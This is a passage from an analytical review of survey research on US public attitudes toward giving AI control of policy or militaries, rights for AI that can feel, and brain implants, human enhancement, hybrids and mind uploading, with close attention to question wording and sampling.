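| The largest militaries | 35% | 49% | 33% | 24% | 38% | 39% | 27% |

More people opposed each proposal than supported it, by 49% to 41% on policy and by 56% to about 35% on the other two. Still, the roughly 35% who supported giving AI control of the world's armies are a large minority.

The wording must have increased support. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that the policy question followed a preamble that gave only reasons to say yes. The preamble stated that "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials". The question then combined taking power away from most human lawmakers with giving it to AI, so a voter who mainly wanted lawmakers to lose power could support the whole proposal. The military question stated that the purpose was to reduce deaths in war,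 as if AI command were already known to do that.

The Quinnipiac University Poll gives some idea of how much the promise of fewer deaths mattered. It asked about AI selecting military targets without making that promise, and 24% of Generation Z adults (those born from 1997 on) supported the idea while 69% opposed it. In the Heartland poll, nearly 40% of voters under 30 supported the far more extreme idea of AI commanding all the largest militaries. The polls differ in method and date as well as wording, but it seems unlikely that young people are more willing to let AI command militaries than select targets.

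Donald Kendal, who speaks for Heartland on the poll, sees an "AI strong man mentality" among young people who have lost faith in institutions. In The Washington Times (2025), he suggested that conservatives were more supportive because they are more cynical about those institutions. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, told the newspaper that the result reflects dissatisfaction with the people in government more than faith in technology. If so, voters could dislike AI and still prefer it to Congress, which would help reconcile the poll with a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), in which only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.

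But in the poll, 57% of those who strongly approved of Trump's performance supported AI control of policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved. If discontent with government were the main cause, the president's opponents should have been the most willing to replace lawmakers with AI. Kendal's account could still hold if Trump's strong supporters like him but despise everyone else in government, though the poll did not measure that.

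Another possibility is that some respondents weren't reading the questions. Among people who said they had voted for Harris in 2024, 13% also said they strongly approved of Trump's performance, and 26% of conservatives said they had voted for Harris. Respondents who chose the first answer every time would produce this pattern, though some voters do hold such mixed views. The first answer was "strongly approve" in the question about Trump's performance, Harris in the one about the 2024 vote, "very conservative" in the one about ideology and "strongly support" for each AI proposal.

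The 13% amount to about 88 people. If all of them answered carelessly in this way, leaving them out would lower overall support for AI control of policy from 41% to about 37%, and support among conservatives from 55% to about 46%, almost the same as among moderates. So carelessness on this scale could explain most of the difference between conservatives and moderates, but not the whole result.

The gap between the parties was small, at 4 points on policy and one point or less on rights and militaries. Rutgers found a clearer difference on a milder question, whether people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who did fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Such confidence might make people more willing to give AI authority, but majorities of both parties in that survey still wanted strict regulation.

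The Heartland poll suggests that many young voters will consider the idea when someone makes the case for it. It does not represent the whole electorate, because it left out everyone over 39 and support for AI control of policy fell with age within the sample, from about half of voters under 30 to 27% of those aged 35 to 39. Asking half the sample the same questions without the preambles would have shown how much of the support came from the wording.

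### Rights for an AI that can feel

People might also give up some control over AI because they think they owe it something. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults from an online panel and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It defines subjective experience as perceiving the world from one's own viewpoint, which includes seeing or hearing things and feeling pleasure or pain. Respondents had to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered the questions on how people should treat such a system.

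| An AI with subjective experience should | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 81% | 8% |
| Be accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| Receive the same respect as people | 49% | 33% | 43% | 37% |
| Have computing rights, such as updates and energy | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
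| Have legal protection from harm | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| Have autonomy, free from others' control | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |

Autonomy in this sense is the opposite of human control. Half the public refused it even to an AI that can feel, but a third would grant it, far more than the share in the Rutgers survey who would let AI decide alone on parole or a loan. Support for human control may therefore rest partly on the belief that AI feels nothing, and that belief could weaken. The typical member of the public put the chance that a feeling AI already existed at 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100.

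Both groups were more willing to give AI duties than freedom. At least 28% of the public must have wanted an AI that can feel to be accountable for its actions while denying it the autonomy to choose them. This seems unfair if accountability means blame, since we don't usually blame people for what others made them do. It makes more sense if respondents were thinking of correcting or shutting down a system that does harm, which is a form of human control.

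Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. A majority (59%) thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. However, more people opposed a government ban on them (41%) than supported one (31%).

Dreksler and colleagues also looked at politics and religion, controlling for age, gender and how often people used AI. Among the public, people further to the right were less likely to support computing rights, legal protection or pet-like care for an AI that can feel. Religion was mainly associated with the public's views on regulation, with more religious people more likely to want immediate regulation and a ban. More religious AI researchers were slightly less willing to give an AI that can feel the same respect as people.

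These results are tentative because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number, and about one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance. If they hold up, religion and right-wing politics are linked to opposite views on regulation, since people further to the right were less keen on governments regulating now. Many American conservatives are also religious, so an average for Republicans could hide a disagreement between those who would ban AI that can feel and those who would not regulate its makers.

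## Attitudes to brain implants, enhanced humans and hybrids

Most Americans were wary of brain chips years before Neuralink first implanted one in a person. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) reports a survey of 4,726 adults, conducted online and by mail in March 2016, about a chip that would give a healthy person a much improved ability to concentrate and process information. The idea worried 69% of them, while no more than half were enthusiastic, and some people were both. Of those surveyed, 66% would not want the chip themselves and 32% would.

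The same people also considered two other enhancements. They split almost evenly on gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, which 48% would want for their own child and 50% would not. For synthetic blood that gives a healthy person more speed, strength and stamina, 35% would want it and 63% would not. Because this was about as unpopular as the chip, the chip's unpopularity in 2016 may have had little to do with computers or the brain.

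Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* covers a larger survey of 10,260 adults from a probability panel, conducted in November 2021. The chip described in this survey would let people process information far more quickly and accurately, and 78% of respondents would not want one, while 20% would. Some 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and 31% were not sure.

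When asked to choose between two statements, 63% said such chips are "meddling with nature" and cross a line that people should not cross, while 35% said humans always try to better themselves and chips are no different. Only 13% called chips good for society, so at least 22% of adults saw them as ordinary self-improvement but did not think their widespread use was a good idea.

More people would want a chip than thought chips would be good for society, so at least 7% would take one without believing that society would benefit. Some of them may want to keep up with other people. Six in ten adults expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip once use became widespread, and a worker whose colleagues all think faster with chips might want one even if she would rather nobody had them.

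The share who would want a chip fell from 32% in 2016 to 20% in 2021, too large a drop to be chance. However, the 2016 description promised better concentration, which someone who is easily distracted might want without wanting to think faster. Most adults in both surveys said they would not want a chip, but because the descriptions differed, the drop is weak evidence that opposition grew.

In 2021, 62% of respondents thought widespread use of brain chips would make people more productive at work, and 59% expected it to lead to innovation and problem-solving. But only 24% thought people would make better decisions, while 31% expected worse decisions and 42% expected no change. This fits poorly with Musk's argument that merging would help people keep up with AI, because people who think faster but judge no better would struggle to control a more intelligent system.

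Larger majorities expected harm, with 78% saying people would start using chips before anyone fully understood the health effects and 70% saying chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people. About half expected hackers to get at people's information a lot of the time, and about half expected frequent unwanted changes to the brain. While 57% thought chips would widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, 10% thought they would narrow it.

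### Treating illness and enhancing healthy people

People support brain chips much more when the chips treat a medical problem. In the 2021 survey, 77% favoured chips that would allow paralysed people to move more and 8% opposed them, while 64% favoured chips to treat age-related decline in mental abilities. Support was lower for chips that would translate thoughts into text (32% in favour, 34% opposed) and for chips that would let people search the internet by thought alone (25% in favour, 42% opposed). About a third were not sure about each of these two uses.

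Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* points out that the questions about text and internet searches did not mention a medical purpose. Both uses could have one. By 2021, researchers had used an implant to turn the thoughts of a patient with a severe spinal cord injury into text, and Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, controls a computer in a similar way. Support would probably have been much higher if the questions had mentioned someone who could not type.

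Treating age-related decline also falls on the border between therapy and enhancement. A chip that slows dementia is therapy, but one that lets a healthy 75-year-old think as quickly as she did at 40 gives her more than the normal ability for her age. Some of the 64% may have accepted this because it would only restore an ability she once had.

In 2016, Pew Research Center also found that 47% of adults considered synthetic blood an appropriate use of technology if it brought people up to their own peak abilities, but only 28% did if it took them far above any human known to date. The pattern was the same for brain implants and gene editing. So people seem to care about how far beyond the human range a technology would take someone, as well as whether that person is ill.

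Public support for human enhancement depends on the method as well as the goal. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* reports that 47% of adults in 2021 were at least somewhat excited about techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately. That question did not specify how the techniques would work. Only 13% said brain chips for this purpose would be good for society. Some of this difference comes from the questions, because it's easier to be excited about an idea than to approve of its widespread use.

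Still, most people don't seem to be put off by faster thinking or brain chips alone. Many like the idea of thinking faster, and most accept a chip for a paralysed patient. They object when a healthy person gets one to think faster, perhaps because brain surgery seems worth the risk for someone who can't move but not for someone who can already think well enough.

The 2021 survey also covered robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn to lift heavy loads, and gene editing for babies. The first column of the table shows support for a medical or assistive use of each technology, such as gene editing to treat an existing disease. The second shows how many people thought using it for enhancement was no different from other ways humans have tried to better themselves.

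| Technology | Favour medical or assistive use | See enhancement as no different from other self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton with built-in AI | 79% | 62% |
| Brain chip | 77% | 35% |
| Gene editing | 71% | 46% |

Support for the medical uses differed by only 8 points, but acceptance of enhancement differed by 27. The exoskeleton did best even though it was the only one of the three with AI built in. It is a mild form of merger, in which AI helps guide a machine attached to the body, but the wearer can take it off at the end of a shift. Many people who object to brain chips may therefore be objecting more to something permanent inside the body than to working closely with a machine.

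### Who would control the chip

Brain chips would be more acceptable to 59% of adults if people could turn the effects on and off, while 31% say this would make no difference and 9% would find the chips less acceptable. Fortune (2022) quoted Pew researcher Alec Tyson on the appeal of a switch: "If I can control this technology, then I'm more open to it." People also want an off switch for AI, but the switch for a brain chip would be controlled by the person who has the chip. If doctors could implant the chips without surgery, 53% would find them more acceptable.

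At least 37% of adults refused a chip for themselves but found chips more acceptable with a switch. Some of them might have taken a chip that had one, while others may still have refused, but less firmly. Fortune described the 78% who would not want a chip as opposing brain chips for better thinking. That overstates the opposition, since people can turn down an implant without objecting to others getting one.

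Even if people could switch a brain chip off, they could still be pressured to get one. An employee might lose her job for refusing, for example. Participants in Pew Research Center's focus groups for the 2016 study broadly agreed that nobody should receive an enhancement against their will. Some US states have already banned employers from requiring implanted devices.

As with AI, people agree more on the need for control than on who should exercise it. In a Pew Research Center survey, 83% wanted brain chips to meet a higher testing standard than medical devices do. About two-thirds wanted the people who get the chips to play a major role in setting standards for their use, and a similar share wanted this for the doctors who implant them. Fewer than half wanted a major role for the companies that make the chips (46%) or for federal agencies (44%).

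Adults were also almost evenly split on government regulation of chips, with half worried more that it would not go far enough and 47% that it would go too far. At least 30% must have worried more about too much regulation even though they wanted chips tested more strictly than medical devices. They may have wanted doctors to do the testing, or doubted that the government would stop at safety rules.

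### Bans on enhanced humans and hybrids

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI that can feel, asked about more extreme forms of merger in its AIMS survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, conducted with 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited them to fit quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

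Respondents rated statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "no opinion". One statement was "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans." Two others used the same wording for "robot-human hybrids" and "sentience in robots/AIs", where sentience meant the capacity to have good and bad experiences.

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, repeated these statements in a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. They added a statement about banning artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans". The table shows the share of people with an opinion who agreed at least somewhat.

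| Support for a ban on | Late 2021 | Supplementary survey, mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
| Sentience in robots or AI | 58% | 70% |
| AI smarter than humans | not asked | 63% |

Leaving out people with no opinion makes the majorities look larger. In 2021, an average of 15% chose "no opinion" on the first three bans. If we count them, about 54% of all respondents supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and about 55% a ban on hybrids. In Pew's autumn 2021 survey, 56% of all respondents called widespread brain chips bad for society, as did 81% of those who took a side. On either basis, more people thought chips bad for society than wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, but the gap is only about two percentage points when everyone is included.

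The rise between the two columns may not be a real change in opinion. The institute also ran its main survey again in April and May 2023, with 1,169 adults, and 62% supported banning sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). The supplementary survey, which began in May, used the same statement and a similar sample, but support was 70%.

The surveys' subject matter is a likely reason for the difference. The main survey was mostly about how people should treat AI that can feel, while the supplementary one was mostly about danger and regulation, and thinking about danger may have made people more supportive of bans. The effect was about 8 points, as large as the rise in support for banning AI-enhanced humans and slightly larger than the rise for hybrids. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience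 (AIMS) Survey*, compared the two main waves on 93 measures and found significant changes in only nine, none of which was support for the bans. Anyone quoting AIMS figures on merger should therefore say which survey they come from.

The agree-or-disagree format probably raised support as well. In the supplementary survey, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both. If the habit of agreeing raised both figures equally, it added about 4 points to each. Subtracting 4 points from support for the bans on hybrids and AI-enhanced humans would still leave clear majorities among people with an opinion.

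The survey did not define "AI-enhanced humans" or "robot-human hybrids", and the Sentience Institute acknowledges that it is unclear what respondents thought they were banning. Taken literally, the terms could cover someone with an AI-powered hearing aid or artificial limb. The institute presumes that respondents were thinking of something more futuristic, like the cyborg policeman in the film *RoboCop*.

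Pew's results support that reading. If 77% of adults favoured brain chips for paralysed people and 54% wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, at least 31% would have held both views. Most of them presumably did not think the ban would stop a paralysed patient from getting an implant. The AIMS figures show that the idea of a part-machine human repels many Americans, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to a law that listed the devices it banned.

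Survey results can also depend on the panel used. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults from the panels they normally use and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. After weighting, 66% of the first group and 57% of the second supported a ban on sentient AI. The Prolific group was more liberal, less religious and much more experienced with AI (64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29%). But measured differences of this kind explained less than a tenth of the gap in support for the three bans on hybrids, AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, so weighting for those differences alone could not have removed the gap.

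Both groups still leaned towards the bans. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, answers to the three statements averaged 4.8 in the usual sample and 4.5 on Prolific. These averages include the statement on sentient AI, so they don't measure only attitudes to merging with machines, but they suggest that Americans had not become much more favourable to merging by the end of 2024.

### Both futures in one survey

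Unusually, the same people answered questions about both futures in AIMS, although they did not have to choose between them. In the supplementary survey, more people supported bans on AI-enhanced humans and hybrids (71% and 72%) than on AI smarter than humans (63%). The difference is too large to be due to chance. The wording may explain some of it, since respondents got no definition of artificial general intelligence and the statement on it didn't ask for a "global" ban. But a large group seems to have been more willing to accept very intelligent machines than part-machine people.

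The survey also asked whether robots and AI should be subservient to humans, which is close to the idea of AI as a tool. Most people agreed in 2021. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found no clear sign that those who agreed most strongly were also the most supportive of the bans. This fits the view that people treat control of AI and merger as separate questions, though a link is harder to detect when most people are on the same side of a question.

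People who thought AI was threatening or likely to cause human extinction were more likely to support bans on AI-enhanced humans, hybrids and sentient AI. Musk, by contrast, argues that the danger of AI makes it necessary to merge with it. People who share his fear were mostly not drawn to merging, and may well have seen it as another way for AI to take over.

### Copying a mind into a computer

The supplementary survey also asked about mind uploading, the most extreme form of merging with machines. One question asked respondents to place themselves on a scale between two views: that uploaded people could use fewer resources, live longer without disease and be more intelligent, or that they might no longer be truly human and uploading could distract everyone from improving the real world. Another question asked whether respondents agreed with a statement in favour of uploading.

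The Sentience Institute reports that 59% opposed uploading, a smaller share than supported banning hybrids. This is surprising because uploading would change a person far more, and people are usually more willing to oppose something than to ban it everywhere.

The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The hybrid statement gave no reason to want hybrids, while one of the uploading questions listed several benefits. Any tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would also have increased support for the ban on hybrids but reduced opposition to uploading. So the lower opposition to uploading is not good evidence that people find it more acceptable.

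People can oppose uploading and still care about an uploaded mind once it exists. The first AIMS survey asked how much moral concern people should show for eleven kinds of robots and AI, from factory robots to video game characters. Pauketat and colleagues report that exact digital copies of human brains were among the kinds that received more concern.

### Newer evidence

Pew Research Center's figures on brain chips date from 2021, when only 5% of adults had heard a lot about the idea of brain chips for faster thinking and 32% had heard a little. Pew republished its 2021 results in response to Neuralink's announcement of its first human implant in January 2024. Since then, Neuralink has gone from one patient to more than 30, and people may have seen a working implant on the news.

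In the 2021 survey, 19% of people who had heard at least a little about such chips thought they were good for society, and 55% thought they were bad. Calculating from the overall results gives figures of about 9% and 57% for everyone else. If learning about chips caused this difference, publicity would win over some undecided people but hardly reduce the opposition. However, the difference may instead arise because people who already like new technology are more likely to read about it.

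People who know more about a technology don't always view it more favorably. In the same survey, Pew Research Center asked about the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information. People who had heard a little or nothing about them more often called them good for society than bad, but among those who had heard a lot, 47% called them bad and 40% good. Publicity about an implant trial that went badly could similarly turn people against brain chips.

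In a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 countries and territories, only 20% of respondents said they would consider having a chip in their brain if the technology reached the market (Simeon, 2024, *Computer chip technology*). In 2021, 20% of Americans said they would want one. These results cannot show whether opinion changed, because the populations differ and considering an implant takes less commitment than wanting one.

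More recent evidence from the University of Wisconsin–Madison concerns AI in general, not implants. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 US adults online in October 2025. They asked what effects using AI in science and technology would have.

| Using AI in science and technology will | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
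|---|---|---|---|
| Allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 66% | 21% | 14% |
| Make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| Cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 40% | 28% | 32% |

At least 30% of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. These views are compatible because both statements are predictions, and someone can expect AI to take humanity past its limits without wanting it to. More people strongly agreed that AI would blur the line between human and machine (21%) than that it would extend human limits (12%).

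The first two rows are not reliable evidence of opinions about merger. Before answering, respondents saw a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps and film recommendations but no implants. Those who worried about telling what is human may have been thinking of fake videos or chatbots that pass for people. Pushing beyond current limits could equally mean curing cancer with the help of AI or changing the human body.

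In the survey, only 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, and 50% disagreed. By contrast, 63% in Pew's 2021 survey thought that putting computer chips in healthy people's brains for faster thinking crossed a line. The questions differ in form and the surveys are four years apart, but the agree-or-disagree format doesn't explain why the 27% is so much lower, because people's tendency to agree with statements would have raised it. Many Americans who think AI will go too far still don't think it is wrong to build it.

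## Who rejects merger and why

Religious commitment predicts Americans' views on brain chips better than any other personal trait that Pew Research Center has reported on. Pew's *Understanding patterns in Americans’ reactions to gene editing, brain chip implants* (2016) measures commitment by how important religion is to people and how often they attend services and pray. Of the least religious adults, 44% would want a chip that improved their concentration, compared with 24% of the most religious.

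In the same survey, 65% of highly religious people thought such chips were meddling with nature, while most of the least religious saw them as ordinary self-improvement, according to Scientific American's *Americans are wary about body enhancement technologies*. When Pew Research Center asked about chips for faster thinking in 2021, 81% of highly religious people and 50% of the least religious called them meddling with nature. Both groups were more critical than in 2016, perhaps because the chips were described differently, but their views still differed widely.

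Some nonreligious people also object. In 2021, 61% of atheists and 55% of agnostics said brain chips were no different from other ways people better themselves, so around four in ten did not agree.

Highly religious people object to more than computers in the brain. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), the full report on the 2021 survey, found that 50% of them saw exoskeletons as no different from other self-improvement, compared with 78% of the least religious. That 28-point gap is nearly as wide as the 31-point gap for chips, even though a worker can take an exoskeleton off. But a 2013 Pew survey about medical treatments that would extend life by decades found smaller religious differences.

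In a 2016 survey, 23% of adults called brain chips for healthy people morally acceptable and 37% called them unacceptable, while most of the rest were not sure. Across the three enhancements in the survey, highly religious people chose "unacceptable" over "acceptable" by about 2.5 to 1, while the least religious chose "acceptable" more often. Some opponents of brain chips compared them to the "mark of the beast", a sign on the followers of an enemy of God in the Book of Revelation.

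Religious people differ from others in age, education and race, which could explain some of these gaps. Pew Research Center checked this for gene editing with a statistical model that held such traits constant. Highly religious people were still about 32 percentage points more likely than the least religious to call gene editing meddling with nature. But the model did not include party, so it can't show how much of that difference would remain among people of the same party.

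### Sex, age and education

Women are warier than men of brain chips. In 2021, 61% of women and 50% of men thought widespread use would be bad for society, while 6% of women and 20% of men thought it would be good. American women are also more religious than men on average, but in 2016 they were still warier than men after Pew took religion into account.

In 2021, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want a chip once Pew had controlled for religion, education and sex. But when the question did not specify a method, adults under 30 liked the idea of enhanced abilities more than older people did, especially greater strength and better vision.

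Education predicts support for some enhancements but does not seem to matter much for brain chips. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 45% called exoskeletons for manual work good for society and 14% bad. Among those with a high school education or less, 25% called them good and 31% bad. But Pew found few differences by education in its 2016 survey, which covered brain chips, gene editing and synthetic blood.

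German evidence on brain devices is consistent with this. In *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, Sattler and Pietralla (2022) surveyed 2,179 adults from a probability panel and found that willingness to use such devices was unrelated to education, stress or poor self-reported mental functioning. The people who might gain most from help with their thinking were therefore no keener than anyone else.

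### How party compares

In their discussion of brain chips, Rainie and colleagues do not break down by party who would want a chip, who thinks chips are bad for society or who sees them as meddling with nature. The party figures they do give concern regulation. The headings of their appendix charts on chips highlight sex and religion, but this is only a hint that party differences were unremarkable.

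| Groups compared | View of brain chips in 2021 | Shares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least religious | They are meddling with nature | 81% and 50% | 31 points |
| Most and least religious | Widespread use is bad for society | 68% and 44% | 24 points |
| Women and men | Widespread use is bad for society | 61% and 50% | 11 points |
| Republicans and Democrats | Greater worry is too much regulation | 62% and at most 36% | At least 26 points |

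The party gap in the last row reflects views of government more than views of chips. The gap was at least as large for driverless cars, which are not implanted, and it was 34 points for exoskeletons. A Democrat and a Republican could both refuse a chip and still disagree about whether the government should regulate it.

Suppose the share of highly religious people were 20 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the share of the least religious 20 points lower. If party had no effect of its own, the share who call chips meddling with nature would be about 6 points higher among Republicans (0.20 × the 31-point gap between the most and least religious). So a strong religious divide can exist alongside a small party gap, because both parties contain many religious and many non-religious people.

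### Beliefs about what is natural

People who say a brain chip meddles with nature might mean that it takes someone beyond human limits, that it puts a machine inside the body, or just that it is strange. Experiments have partly separated these objections.

For *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (2022), Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues ran six experiments using short stories about people with brain implants that affected memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved when an implant relieved an ailment, and even when it raised someone to the best human performance, but they were more opposed to implants that gave superhuman abilities. Since every story involved an implant, a dislike of machines in the body can't explain why some implants received more approval than others. The results match what Pew found in 2016.

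Sattler and Pietralla randomly assigned each person to read about a device that either stimulates the brain or connects it to a computer. They varied whether the device was for treatment or enhancement and whether it was worn or implanted. People found enhancement less morally acceptable than treatment, and implanted devices less acceptable than worn ones. Surgery is riskier than wearing a headband, so the lower acceptance of implants could reflect fear of harm more than a belief that they are unnatural. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* cites earlier research in which people preferred methods that seemed more natural and less invasive, two qualities that often go together.

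People may also object to merger partly because it is unusual. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues recruited 501 Spanish speakers for an experiment on drugs and changes to the body. In one story, a researcher took a pill to concentrate better and win a promotion. Participants read that 10% to 20%, about half, or 80% to 90% of the people who might benefit used the product, and then rated its use on scales from 0 to 10.

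Approval of enhancement rose when more people used the product, with most of the rise coming as use went from the lowest level to about half of people. Approval of treatment did not change. The effect on enhancement was small, with an average correlation of 0.16, so how common the product was explained less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. None of the products was a brain implant, and people may find surgery harder to get used to than a pill. But if the effect extends to implants, some opposition to them would fade as more people got one.

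### Disgust and purity

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues looked for the causes of moral opposition to mind uploading, the most extreme form of merger. They ran four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story in which a scientist puts tiny machines into his brain, where they replace his neurons one by one and copy how each works to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how much they approved of what he had done.

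People who cared more about purity, for example by valuing chastity, condemned the scientist more in all four studies. People who were more easily disgusted by sex, such as by hearing strangers have sex, also condemned the scientist more in the two studies that measured this. Disgust at germs and dirt made no detectable difference in the one study that included it alongside sexual disgust. Fans of science fiction were consistently more approving. In the last study, of 303 Finnish students, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together explained only 9% of the variation in approval.

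None of the studies directly tested whether disgust causes condemnation by making some participants feel more disgusted than others. Between studies, the researchers changed the story so that the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them, but this made little difference to how disgusting people found his actions. Average disgust ratings were below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so mind uploading does not seem to revolt most people. A traditional view of the body might lead someone both to dislike hearing about sex and to oppose uploading, without either reaction causing the other.

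In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo said his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but "cannot make heads or tails" of it. The link with purity is easier to understand, since many religions have rules about what may enter or alter the body. In the American study, religious people condemned uploading more even when the researchers took purity into account. In the first Finnish study, however, religion no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for purity and other moral values.

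### Fear of losing one's identity

Someone might refuse to merge because they think they would no longer be the same person afterward. Laakasuo's group came close to testing this in two experiments with visitors to a Finnish library. In the first, 160 people read about a scientist who moved his mind into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Where his mind went made no detectable difference to their reactions, although a chimpanzee's body might have seemed worse than a human-looking one if people feared that he would lose himself. With only about 40 people reading each version, the study could have missed a modest effect.

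In the second experiment, 221 people read versions in which the scientist's heart either stopped or kept beating after his brain activity ended. Some versions also described how he felt in the computer, to make clear that he was still alive. Neither change affected approval. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to moving a mind, wherever it goes.

They also argue that people don't see uploading as death, citing in part a finding that participants who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. But this finding may be backwards. All four questions on suicide expressed acceptance of it, and according to the paper, higher scores meant more acceptance. On that scoring, participants who accepted suicide approved of uploading more, as we would expect if people did see uploading as a kind of death. Either way, the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers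 included moral values in the analysis.

Rejection may also be related to beliefs about the soul. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 people online. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.6 among people who believed the mind ends with the body, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among those who believed in some form of afterlife. Believers may think a computer can't hold a soul, which would be an objection about identity, or they may have less need of a technological afterlife. The study did not manipulate anyone's beliefs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

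The researchers also avoided the hardest problem of identity by having the scientist's body die in the story, so that participants would not imagine two copies of the same mind. A better test would compare this version with one in which the original wakes up beside the copy, or one in which the copy has lost some memories.

The evidence on less extreme technologies is indirect. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* reports that people were less willing to use technology that augments the mind than technology that augments movement. It suggests that people may feel mental augmentation affects the self and their moral agency. When participants explained their moral judgements in their own words, they mentioned manipulation, risk, autonomy, unnaturalness and fairness. Worries about autonomy and manipulation are close to a fear of losing oneself, but someone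 can worry that a company will control their chip and still expect to remain the same person.

### Fairness

Most Americans expect brain chips to widen the gap between rich and poor. If this is why they oppose enhancement, making it available to everyone should reduce their opposition. Martín and colleagues tested this in another experiment, with a sample recruited to represent Spanish adults. Across the stories, the share of people who could get a product they wanted ranged from 10% to 90%.

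Access had no detectable effect on approval, and wide availability did not significantly raise approval of enhancement in particular. On a scale from 0 to 10, approval averaged 7.8 for treatment and 5.8 for enhancement. When more people could get a product, participants expected more people to use it, and those who expected wide use of an enhancement approved of it more. Access might therefore have a small indirect effect on approval by making enhancement seem normal.

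The stories said how many people could get the product, but a scarce product might be allocated by lottery or need, so the study did not quite test whether people object to enhancement reserved for the rich. The researchers had also planned for 500 participants but had 347 after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, which made a small effect harder to detect.

People can also have other kinds of fairness in mind. *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?* (Faber, Savulescu and Douglas, 2016) sets out two explanations for opposition to drugs that improve thinking. Users may be seen as not deserving their success because they gain an unfair advantage, or because an achievement that depends on a drug is hollow. Giving everyone the drug would remove the unfair advantage but wouldn't make the achievement any less hollow.

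### The people who favour merger

Brooks and colleagues ran the largest survey of transhumanist attitudes discussed here, with 6,840 respondents, but they did not seek a representative sample of the public. They recruited most respondents through online fan communities and at fan conventions. The sample included anime fans, Star Wars fans and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). The researchers added a group of students from a university in east Texas for comparison.

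Respondents rated five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, uploading one's mind before death, nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, and using technology to evolve humankind. The table shows the average rating across all five.

| Group | Number | Everyone | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars fans | 236 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
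| Furries | 1,507 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Anime fans | 4,770 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Students | 327 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Men scored higher overall, but sex accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in scores, while group membership accounted for about 4%. Men scored about half a point higher than everyone else among anime fans, Star Wars fans and students. The difference was statistically significant only among anime fans, probably because the other two groups were too small to confirm it. Furries were the only group in which men scored about the same as everyone else.

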